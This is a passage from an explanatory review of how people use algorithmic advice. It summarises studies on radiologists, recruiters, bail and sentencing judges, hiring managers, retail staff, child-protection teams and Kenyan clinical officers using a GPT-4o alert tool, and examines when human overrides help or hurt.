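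Nobody in the experiment worked under such a system, so the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the cases left to them as they read the mixed set. They might not, since some clinicians took a missing score partly as reassurance. The calculation also treats each finding separately, but one X-ray can raise several questions, and a radiologist who has to look at the image for one of them saves little time by skipping the others.

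### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Another reason for disappointing results is that people stop examining cases themselves once a tool is good enough, as the effort model of Athey and colleagues predicts. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 freelance recruiters, paid their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview.

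He told the recruiters to consider only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good each one was at maths. Recruiters had either no tool or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision, and the other 32 counted.

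The table combines the estimated effect of each tool with the average for recruiters who had no tool. The third column also accounts for confidence. A recruiter who is extremely confident scores 10 if right and 1 if wrong.

| Tool | Correct decisions | Score with confidence | Tool's advice followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | n/a | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% | 30 |
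| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better of the two imperfect tools led to worse decisions because recruiters who had it paid less attention. But the evidence that decisions were worse is weak. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the score that includes confidence is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

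The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the idea of falling asleep. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, while those with the 75% tool spent half as long again. In the model of Athey and colleagues, people should work hardest when they have no tool. Recruiters with the 75% tool may have needed the extra time to check advice that was often wrong. The number of clicks, which measures how many parts of an application a recruiter opened, averaged between eight and nine in every group.

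Recruiters' experience also seems to matter. The 75% tool raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points among recruiters who reported considerable experience and by almost nothing among the rest. The perfect tool raised it by 11 points among the experienced recruiters and 17 among the rest. This pattern is consistent with experienced recruiters overriding their tools more often, though the groups are small.

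### How the tool would have done alone

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of using the tool alone. The better tool alone would have been right 85% of the time, compared with about 74% for recruiters who used it. The weaker tool alone would have done as well as the recruiters who had it. On this view, the recruiters intervened too much, and the company should have taken them off the task.

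Based on the published averages, recruiters with the 85%-accurate tool overrode it on about 26 of every 100 applications. About 8 of those overrides corrected a mistake and 18 created one. They were better than random, since recruiters rejected about half of the tool's wrong recommendations and only about a fifth of its right ones. But overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, and fewer than a third of these were. Even recruiters who knew that their tool was right more than 99% of the time overrode it on 15% of applications, and were wrong every time.

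The same arithmetic suggests that the measure of how often recruiters followed the weaker tool may not mean what it seems to. If they followed it only 53% of the time and still got 75% right, they must have corrected about 24 of its 25 mistakes in every 100 applications. That is hard to believe of people who got 72% right without help.

Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two tools differed in more than the accuracy figure. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording could have changed how closely recruiters checked. He expects the difference in time to hold up in a repeat of the experiment, but not the difference in accuracy.

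Recruiters with the better tool did about two points better than those with no AI, although that difference could be chance. Some retellings overstate the results. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, says that these recruiters also made worse decisions than those with no AI.

The task favours Collins's remedy. The recruiters had only a short file, and the tools came from a contest to predict maths ability from the same survey. When filling a real vacancy, recruiters may learn things in conversation that are not in any tool's data, and the experiment can't show how much paying attention helps when there is more to find.

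### Distrust, overconfidence and double counting

Radiologists and fact-checkers both moved their assessments too little towards the algorithm's, but the researchers, two of whom worked on both studies, explain this differently. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* attributes the fact-checkers' mistakes mainly to overconfidence in their own evidence, while the radiologists' weights of 0.26 and 0.88 suggest that they distrusted the algorithm.

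The two mistakes can lead to the same decision. If the cutoff is 50%, only the ratio of the weights matters, and both groups gave the algorithm's evidence half as much weight as their own or less. But the remedies differ:

- **Distrust:** the designer should show people how accurate the algorithm is, and on which kinds of case.
- **Overconfidence:** the designer should show people how often they themselves are wrong.
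- **Double counting:** the designer should make clear which facts the algorithm has already used, or train it to report only what people tend to miss.

Kong and colleagues' warning that more trust can backfire also applies to the radiologists. In the example of the patient whom the radiologist and the algorithm both put at 30% because of the same shadow, a radiologist who gave both judgements full weight but still counted them as separate would arrive at 51% instead of 37%.

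More information about the algorithm might not help. Before they started, the radiologists saw a summary of its accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its scores. In a survey at the end, only 16% said it was inaccurate. They also had to confirm that it used only the X-ray, but they still double counted.

Self-knowledge may matter for radiologists as well. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists, counting yes-or-no answers on 15 findings. Accuracy was 90.1% without the scores and 90.6% with them. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate alone, those with a smaller gap between their confidence and their actual accuracy gained more. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra gain of half a percentage point, as much as the average gain.

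That suggests a hospital could check how well radiologists judge their own accuracy before deciding who should see the scores. But the finding is tentative, because it is a correlation and was no longer statistically clear when Martin measured the match between confidence and accuracy in two other ways.

### Two years of use in a hospital system

The recruiters worked for about an hour and the radiologists for a few sessions at most, so neither experiment shows how people use a tool once they know it well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) uses records of more than 100,000 scans to follow nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs.

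At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. If the early rejections came from distrust, experience seems to have reduced it without any change in design. But some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

Greater agreement with the software doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. Radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking as they got busier, since the number of scans each one read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but most diagnostic mistakes wouldn't show up in death rates.

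The follow-up scans test overrides more directly. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot within 30 days in 54% of the later scans. Some of those diagnoses were probably false alarms, but others may have been correct, because a clot can dissolve in that time.

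## Courts: what judges did with risk scores

Bail looks like a decision that an algorithm could greatly improve. A judge decides in a few minutes whether someone who has just been arrested can wait for trial at home, and the answer depends largely on whether that person would miss court or commit a crime if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated an algorithm making these decisions in New York City. In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

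Courts, however, mostly use algorithms to advise judges, and the effects have been much smaller. Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that these tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

The gain from replacing judges with an algorithm doesn't carry over to advising them, because it comes from jailing a different group of defendants. Suppose a judge jails 20 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would also jail 20, but only ten of the same people. The algorithm does better by jailing ten risky people she would release and releasing ten safer people she would jail. A judge who gets the score as advice may make only one of those changes. If she follows the advice only when it is to jail someone, she jails 30 people. If she follows it only when it is to release someone, she jails ten, and crime may rise. If she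 keeps to her own view whenever they disagree, she jails the same 20 people as before.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The most direct way to measure a score's effect is to give it to judges in some cases and withhold it in others. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge either imposes cash bail or releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

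Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found in preliminary data that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It seemed to make decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gender gap. It did not substantially change racial gaps.

A trial like this can also show whether decisions got better, even though nobody knows how the people held on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. As an invented example, suppose cases are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000 each. Without the PSA, the judge imposes cash bail on 300 people, and 150 of those she releases misbehave. With the PSA, she imposes it on 280, and 155 of those she releases misbehave. The number in each group who would misbehave if she released everyone, T,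 is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

- Without the PSA, T − 150 of the 300 people with cash bail would have misbehaved, so 450 − T of them got it needlessly.
- With the PSA, T − 155 of the 280 would have misbehaved, so 435 − T got it needlessly.

T cancels out when we compare the two groups. With the PSA, 15 fewer people face needless bail, and five more of those released misbehave. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is compared with the other.

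*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of comparison on the actual trial and found that the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Following it every time would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's own. This last finding is less precise because following the PSA would have meant releasing some people whom the judge held, and nobody knows how they would have behaved.

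The judge may have made better decisions than the PSA recommended without predicting risk more accurately. A recommendation combines a ranking of defendants by risk with a cutoff, and Imai and colleagues calculate that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a county puts great weight on preventing missed court dates and new crimes. A judge who agreed with the ranking but set a more lenient cutoff would then impose needless bail less often. The trial shows that providing the PSA achieved little, but not whether the judge predicted risk better than the PSA or had different priorities.

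### Judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separate a judge's skill from her severity by comparing her with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they compare misconduct (missing court or being arrested again before the case ends) among those people with the misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how many people to release will do exactly as well as it does in this comparison.

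One study covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge saw a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges went against 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, so here too some outcomes are unknown. But because the court's shift system assigned cases to judges almost at random, Angelova and colleagues could plot misconduct against release rates for strict and lenient judges, and extend the line to an imaginary judge who released everyone. From this they estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if all were released. They repeated this for people below each risk score to estimate the algorithm's results at other release rates.

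About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate, with a wide margin of error, that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. Without the random assignment of cases, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. A more cautious estimate, which extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge, still puts the share at 87% or more.

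Of the people the judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the people they detained would have misbehaved, so the judges detained safer people than they released. The difference between 15.9% and 14.7% could be due to chance, but careful selection should have brought the rate among released people well below 14.7%.

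The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show reliably which judges these were, so Angelova and colleagues compare the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The judges who very probably did worse raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the others lowered it by 1.5 points. Performance was fairly stable, since results in the first half of a judge's cases predicted results in the second half.

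The two groups of judges went against the algorithm about equally often, at the same risk scores and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used. Judges who had been police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but no other background characteristic, including years of experience, party and a law degree, clearly distinguished the two.

The remaining explanation is private information, which Angelova and colleagues tested for by training a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. The predicted decisions of both groups were about equally good, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The actual decisions were better than the predicted ones for the better judges and worse for the weaker judges, so whatever the judges used beyond those inputs must have improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second's.

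In the records, the weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors that do predict it, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

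The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, most of the people affected had low risk scores. Release rates for non-white defendants fell by 10 points, compared with less than one for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not change noticeably.

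Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from prediction. They more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, while the weaker judges more often set money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, judges who require them will look better at deciding whom to release, even if they release the same people as other judges. Angelova and colleagues also found that the other facts recorded in the report, such as homelessness and the details of the charge, explained little of either group's performance.

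This is good evidence that some people can improve on an algorithm they are free to override, and suggestive evidence that they do so by using private information. It also means that giving all judges the same freedom to override would suit some of them badly. But a court could not easily restrict only the weaker judges, because it would first have to identify them.

### A recommendation without a new prediction

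Fear could also explain the strong reaction to someone else's violent crime. Albright points out that a widely noticed crime may draw attention to lenient judges, which makes a mistaken release worse for them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) is the main field test of recommendation dependence, the idea that advice can change the personal consequences of being wrong.

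The test uses a bail reform in Kentucky. For each defendant, a court officer answered 12 questions and added up a score from 0 to 24. The officer then phoned a judge, who could learn whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the exact score. The judge decided within minutes whether to set money bail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky defendant who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he couldn't pay $7,500.

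In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for people at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. The risk score stayed the same, so a judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk got no new prediction. If recommendations affected decisions only by giving judges information about the defendant, decisions shouldn't have changed.

In Albright's model, recommendations change judges' decisions because the legislature takes some of the blame when a judge follows one and the person misbehaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people given money bail stay in jail and the judge receives 2 units of blame for each of them, an average of 1 unit each time she sets money bail. If she sets no money bail and the person misbehaves, she receives 10 units. She will then set no money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is at most 10%.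 If following a recommendation of no money bail halves the blame to 5 units, the threshold rises to 20%. McLaughlin and Spiess's model also makes the recommended action safer for the judge, but does so by adding a penalty for errors made against the advice.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges set no money bail in about 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points compared with high-risk cases, an increase of about half.

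She also compared people just below and just above the cutoffs. Someone with 13 points poses nearly the same risk as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 gets a recommendation under the new law. The table shows how much more often judges set no money bail for people just below each cutoff than for those just above it.

| Cutoff | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
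| Moderate to high (only moderate gets a recommendation after the law) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (both get the same recommendation after the law) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Some of the 6.2 points may come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. In the second row, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap after it, which suggests that judges already considered the level in about 80% of cases. At the moderate–high cutoff, the level's full effect can then be at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points, so its use in the remaining 20% of cases explains at most 1.6 points of the change. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation. Before the law, judges set no money bail in about 16% of cases near this cutoff, so the recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common.

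There is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without a new score, but it is less clear that blame is the reason. Judges knew from the law what the legislature wanted, and some may have complied out of respect for its wishes. They also had to give a reason for going against the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Judges may even have learned about risk from the recommendations. "Moderate" means riskier than "low" but doesn't give a probability, so a recommendation to release people with that label might have suggested that they were safer than judges had assumed. That can't easily explain the change for people charged with minor offences who had a score of 0. The share of them with no money bail rose by about 15 points, from 66%, although judges already knew that they were low-risk.

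Albright's results cover judges' decisions but not defendants' later behavior, so they don't show whether the recommendation improved those decisions. They do show how much the designer's choice of cutoff matters. A cutoff that matched the judges' existing leniency would have recommended no money bail only for scores below 4. The legislature chose 14, so scores between the two cutoffs received a different recommendation than they would have under the lower one.

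More lenient bail doesn't necessarily reduce jail populations, since many people given money bail pay it and are released. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, which used risk scores to recommend less incarceration for many people, had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

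Elections provide separate evidence on blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Public scrutiny changes that quickly around an election, but a judge's private information probably doesn't. However, a judge who wants to look tough might detain more high-risk people whatever the algorithm recommends, so the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation.

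Following a score can also damage a judge's reputation. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores, and notes that relying on a score that misrepresents risk can undermine an official's legitimacy. Recommendation dependence should therefore be weaker where people distrust the tool, because following it gives judges less protection from blame.

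### When judges have aims that the score leaves out

All these comparisons evaluate judges only on how well they prevent misconduct or reoffending. A judge who legitimately has other goals too isn't necessarily making a mistake when she goes against the score. This is clearest in sentencing, where the law lets judges consider more than future risk.

Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies and recommended alternatives to prison for those with low scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the effects of introducing the scores. Judges changed their sentences in response, but they also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they had other aims. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

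The 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper reports that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame.

Suppose a 20-year-old man has a 60% chance of reoffending, a 45-year-old man has a 40% chance, and there is one prison place. If researchers compare the judge with the algorithm by counting only new crimes, they will treat sending the older man to prison as a prediction error, even if the judge knew both figures and decided that the younger man deserved another chance. They will then overstate what the court could gain from following the algorithm. Neither more accurate scores nor training in how to read them will change her decision.

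The designer has to decide whether the judge's aim is legitimate. If it is, the recommendation should allow for it, for instance by giving less weight to age, even though this makes the score a worse predictor of crime. If it isn't, the problem is conflicting goals, which a better display won't fix.

Bail reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges might still have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis with each kind weighted by its estimated cost to society. They found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. The share was at least 74% in every group of defendants they examined, whether grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

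A concern for racial fairness doesn't seem to explain the poor results either. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm in release rates for people with the same risk of misconduct, but the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar check in their simulation and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities.

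These checks can't detect an aim that doesn't show up in the data. A bail judge might release a riskier defendant because he would otherwise lose his job or because he has children to look after. This would breach her instructions under that city's law, but it wouldn't show that she had misjudged the risk.

A judge whose departures from the algorithm follow a pattern may be pursuing another aim. If she consistently favours young defendants, as Virginia's records suggest judges there did, a model trained on her past decisions will predict that leniency. The weaker bail judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the algorithm, but the part of their behaviour that a model could predict from the algorithm's inputs accounted for only 0.7 of those points, or 1.0 when the model also used the other facts in the report judges read before the hearing. The judges generally made up their minds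 from that report, so they had few other facts on which to base a consistent policy. Most of the harm therefore looks more like inconsistency than the pursuit of another aim.

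## Hiring, retail, child protection and clinics: overrides in daily work

Hiring managers at 15 companies had much the same freedom as the bail judges. They saw a computer's rating of each applicant but could still hire whomever they preferred. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) compared managers who often went against the rating with those who rarely did.

### Managers who overrule a job test

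The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants answered online questions about their technical skills, personality and reasoning, and an algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The companies' main worry was turnover, since they paid for training and half of the workers who left were gone within 99 days. After the companies introduced the test, new workers stayed about a quarter longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

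Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over a better-rated one. Suppose five green applicants and five lower-rated yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. She has hired the yellow over three greens, which makes three exceptions. The most she could have made is 15, by hiring three yellows over all five greens, so her exception rate is 3/15, or 20%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

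In records of 445 managers and 91,000 hires, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6% less time, among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful information the test missed, more exceptions should have been associated with better hires.

The records list who was hired but not who received an offer, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had declined looks like an exception. The result held when the researchers kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant declined.

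They also identified applicants who were passed over for someone with a lower rating but hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Compared with reds hired as exceptions, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. This comparison may overstate the test's value because it leaves out the greens whom managers never hired, some of whom may have interviewed very badly.

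Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers.

Frequent overriding was a warning sign in these companies, whereas the number of overrides didn't distinguish better bail judges from worse ones. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting exceptions, particularly for the managers who make the most, or giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. They don't recommend banning exceptions altogether, because some managers may have valuable information, and they expect private information to matter more in skilled jobs.

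### Prices, orders and boxes

Retail managers also override recommendations, and many of these overrides seem to come from habit. The fashion chain Zara gave managers recommended prices for its clearance sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven of these campaigns and found that managers followed few recommendations at first. They were more likely to follow one that matched the rule of thumb they had used before.

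Zara then changed what the screen showed managers but kept the same method for calculating prices. Showing managers a measure of revenue had no clear effect. Adding a reference point for that measure raised compliance, and managers became less likely to cut a price that the system recommended keeping. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers as crediting "small changes on the information presented to managers". According to IESE Business School, compliance rose most among the managers who had ignored the system most.

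Store managers also resist recommendations about reordering stock. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that they put off orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it hadn't recommended.

Some overrides do add information. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, found that when merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool, they lowered profit on average but raised it for products in their growth stage. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes similarly mixed results at a large retailer. Managers improved on the forecasts when the model had little past data or conditions were uncertain, but they could make them worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had incentives that conflicted with the company's.

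Warehouse workers may override an algorithm because its instructions are awkward to carry out. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages. In slides on the study, Imdahl reports that about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box and that packing time rose by about 50%.

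Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers depart from the instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer avoids a solution that is hard to carry out, such as a very tight arrangement of items. Better data would help with information deviations, but complexity deviations call for instructions that people are willing and able to follow.

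The researchers therefore built an algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Sun and colleagues report that, for the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut packing time by 4.5%. Miller (2020) puts the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*.

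A larger box wastes space, but a tight one saves nothing if the packer tries it, gives up and starts again. Anticipating deviations works here because they are predictable and accommodating them wastes little space, though about four-fifths of the switching remained. An employer that adjusted its hiring recommendations to its managers' mistakes in the same way would build those mistakes into the advice.

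### A score that helped without directing the decision

In one child-protection agency, a risk score seems to have improved decisions even though workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30% of them.

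The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For randomly selected families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score reflected the child's estimated chance of entering foster care within two years, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20.

The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the new allegation, which the team heard in full before seeing the score. The score and the team could therefore each contribute something to the decision, and the workers knew what the score left out. Their training included the case of a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate however low the score.

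The researchers measured harm using hospital records from across the state:

| Outcome | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 |

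This is promising but not conclusive. All six components of the index moved in the right direction, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level in the full sample. The researchers had registered the components in advance, but not the method of combining them or the focus on the worst 1%. They found no clear change in new reports to the agency or in removals to foster care. However, children whose team tried to see the score but couldn't because it was temporarily unavailable fared about the same as the control group, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

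Access to the score did not raise the number of investigations, even among children with high scores, but it changed which children the teams investigated. They investigated more of those who suffered harm and fewer of those in better health. An agency that judged the tool by compliance would have concluded that it had no effect.

Notes from the meetings suggest this happened because teams with the score paid more attention to things it didn't cover, such as the family's structure and recent changes in its circumstances. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of that history.

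They also point out that a high risk doesn't always mean that another investigation would help. Among children with the highest score, 30% had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year. The researchers estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. This estimate depends on assumptions about what the algorithm's decisions would have led to, because it didn't decide any child's case in the trial.

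The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Without it, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. This gap nearly disappeared when the score was available. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

A second trial found that decisions did follow the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and reported the results in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities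 widened. Part of the fall in reports may come from the placements themselves, because children in foster care spend less time with the families those reports would concern.

### When a fault made the scores wrong

Overrides alone don't show that people know anything useful, as the job test demonstrates. A software fault at another child-protection agency provided a better test. Its call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to pass on for investigation. For a time, the system miscalculated some information about families' past contact with the agency, so some displayed scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a wrong score.

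Suppose the screen shows a score of 15 for two calls. The score is correct for the first call, but the second should have scored 6, and nobody at the agency knows that. A worker who relied on the screen would treat the two calls alike. So would one who distrusted the tool in general or preferred to investigate nearly everything, because neither attitude depends on whether the score is correct. If workers follow the score less often on calls like the second, they must know something related to the correct score. This assumes that the fault affected calls for reasons unrelated to how workers decide.

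Because of the fault, there was also a second score that the workers never saw. The researchers could use it to check the workers' disagreements with the displayed score without knowing how any case turned out, which avoided the usual problem of unseen outcomes.

The workers may have relied on information that the algorithm would also have used if the fault hadn't occurred, since they could still look up the correct family history in the agency's data system. The study is therefore strong evidence that people can catch a tool's errors, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works properly. It also gives agencies a reason to keep the underlying records open to staff. If the screen had shown only the score, the workers would have been much less likely to notice the errors.

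Child protection call screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the agency introduced it, so they weren't simply ignoring it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that they also used their experience and outside information to pass calls on despite low displayed scores.

### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and respond with one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow is an alert the officer may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

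*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how many of the problems in developing the tool concerned when it gave feedback and what it showed when there was no concern. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Early designs also showed nothing when there was no concern, so officers waited in case a warning was coming; showing a green tick instead solved this.

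Penda randomly gave about half of its officers access to the tool in early 2025, and the study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the first month, officers received training but no coaching. After that, respected colleagues coached them, and Penda showed each officer how often she left a red alert unresolved and how she ranked among her peers.

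| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance. After coaching began, the tool prevented about 5.5 diagnosis errors and 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. At the start, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as officers without it would have if they had seen the alerts. That share later fell to 20% for officers with the tool but stayed at about 40% for those without it. Penda also made the tool faster during the first month, so the improvement may not be due to coaching alone.

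The officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the share changed little among officers without the tool.

But the doctors rated written records, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can improve the ratings without improving care. Among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

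The doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits when the final response on treatment was green, compared with 68% when it was red. Officers who take a green tick as approval will therefore miss many errors.

### A larger test of patients' health

A second trial at Penda, published in June 2026, tested whether the tool affected patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered from a missed diagnosis.

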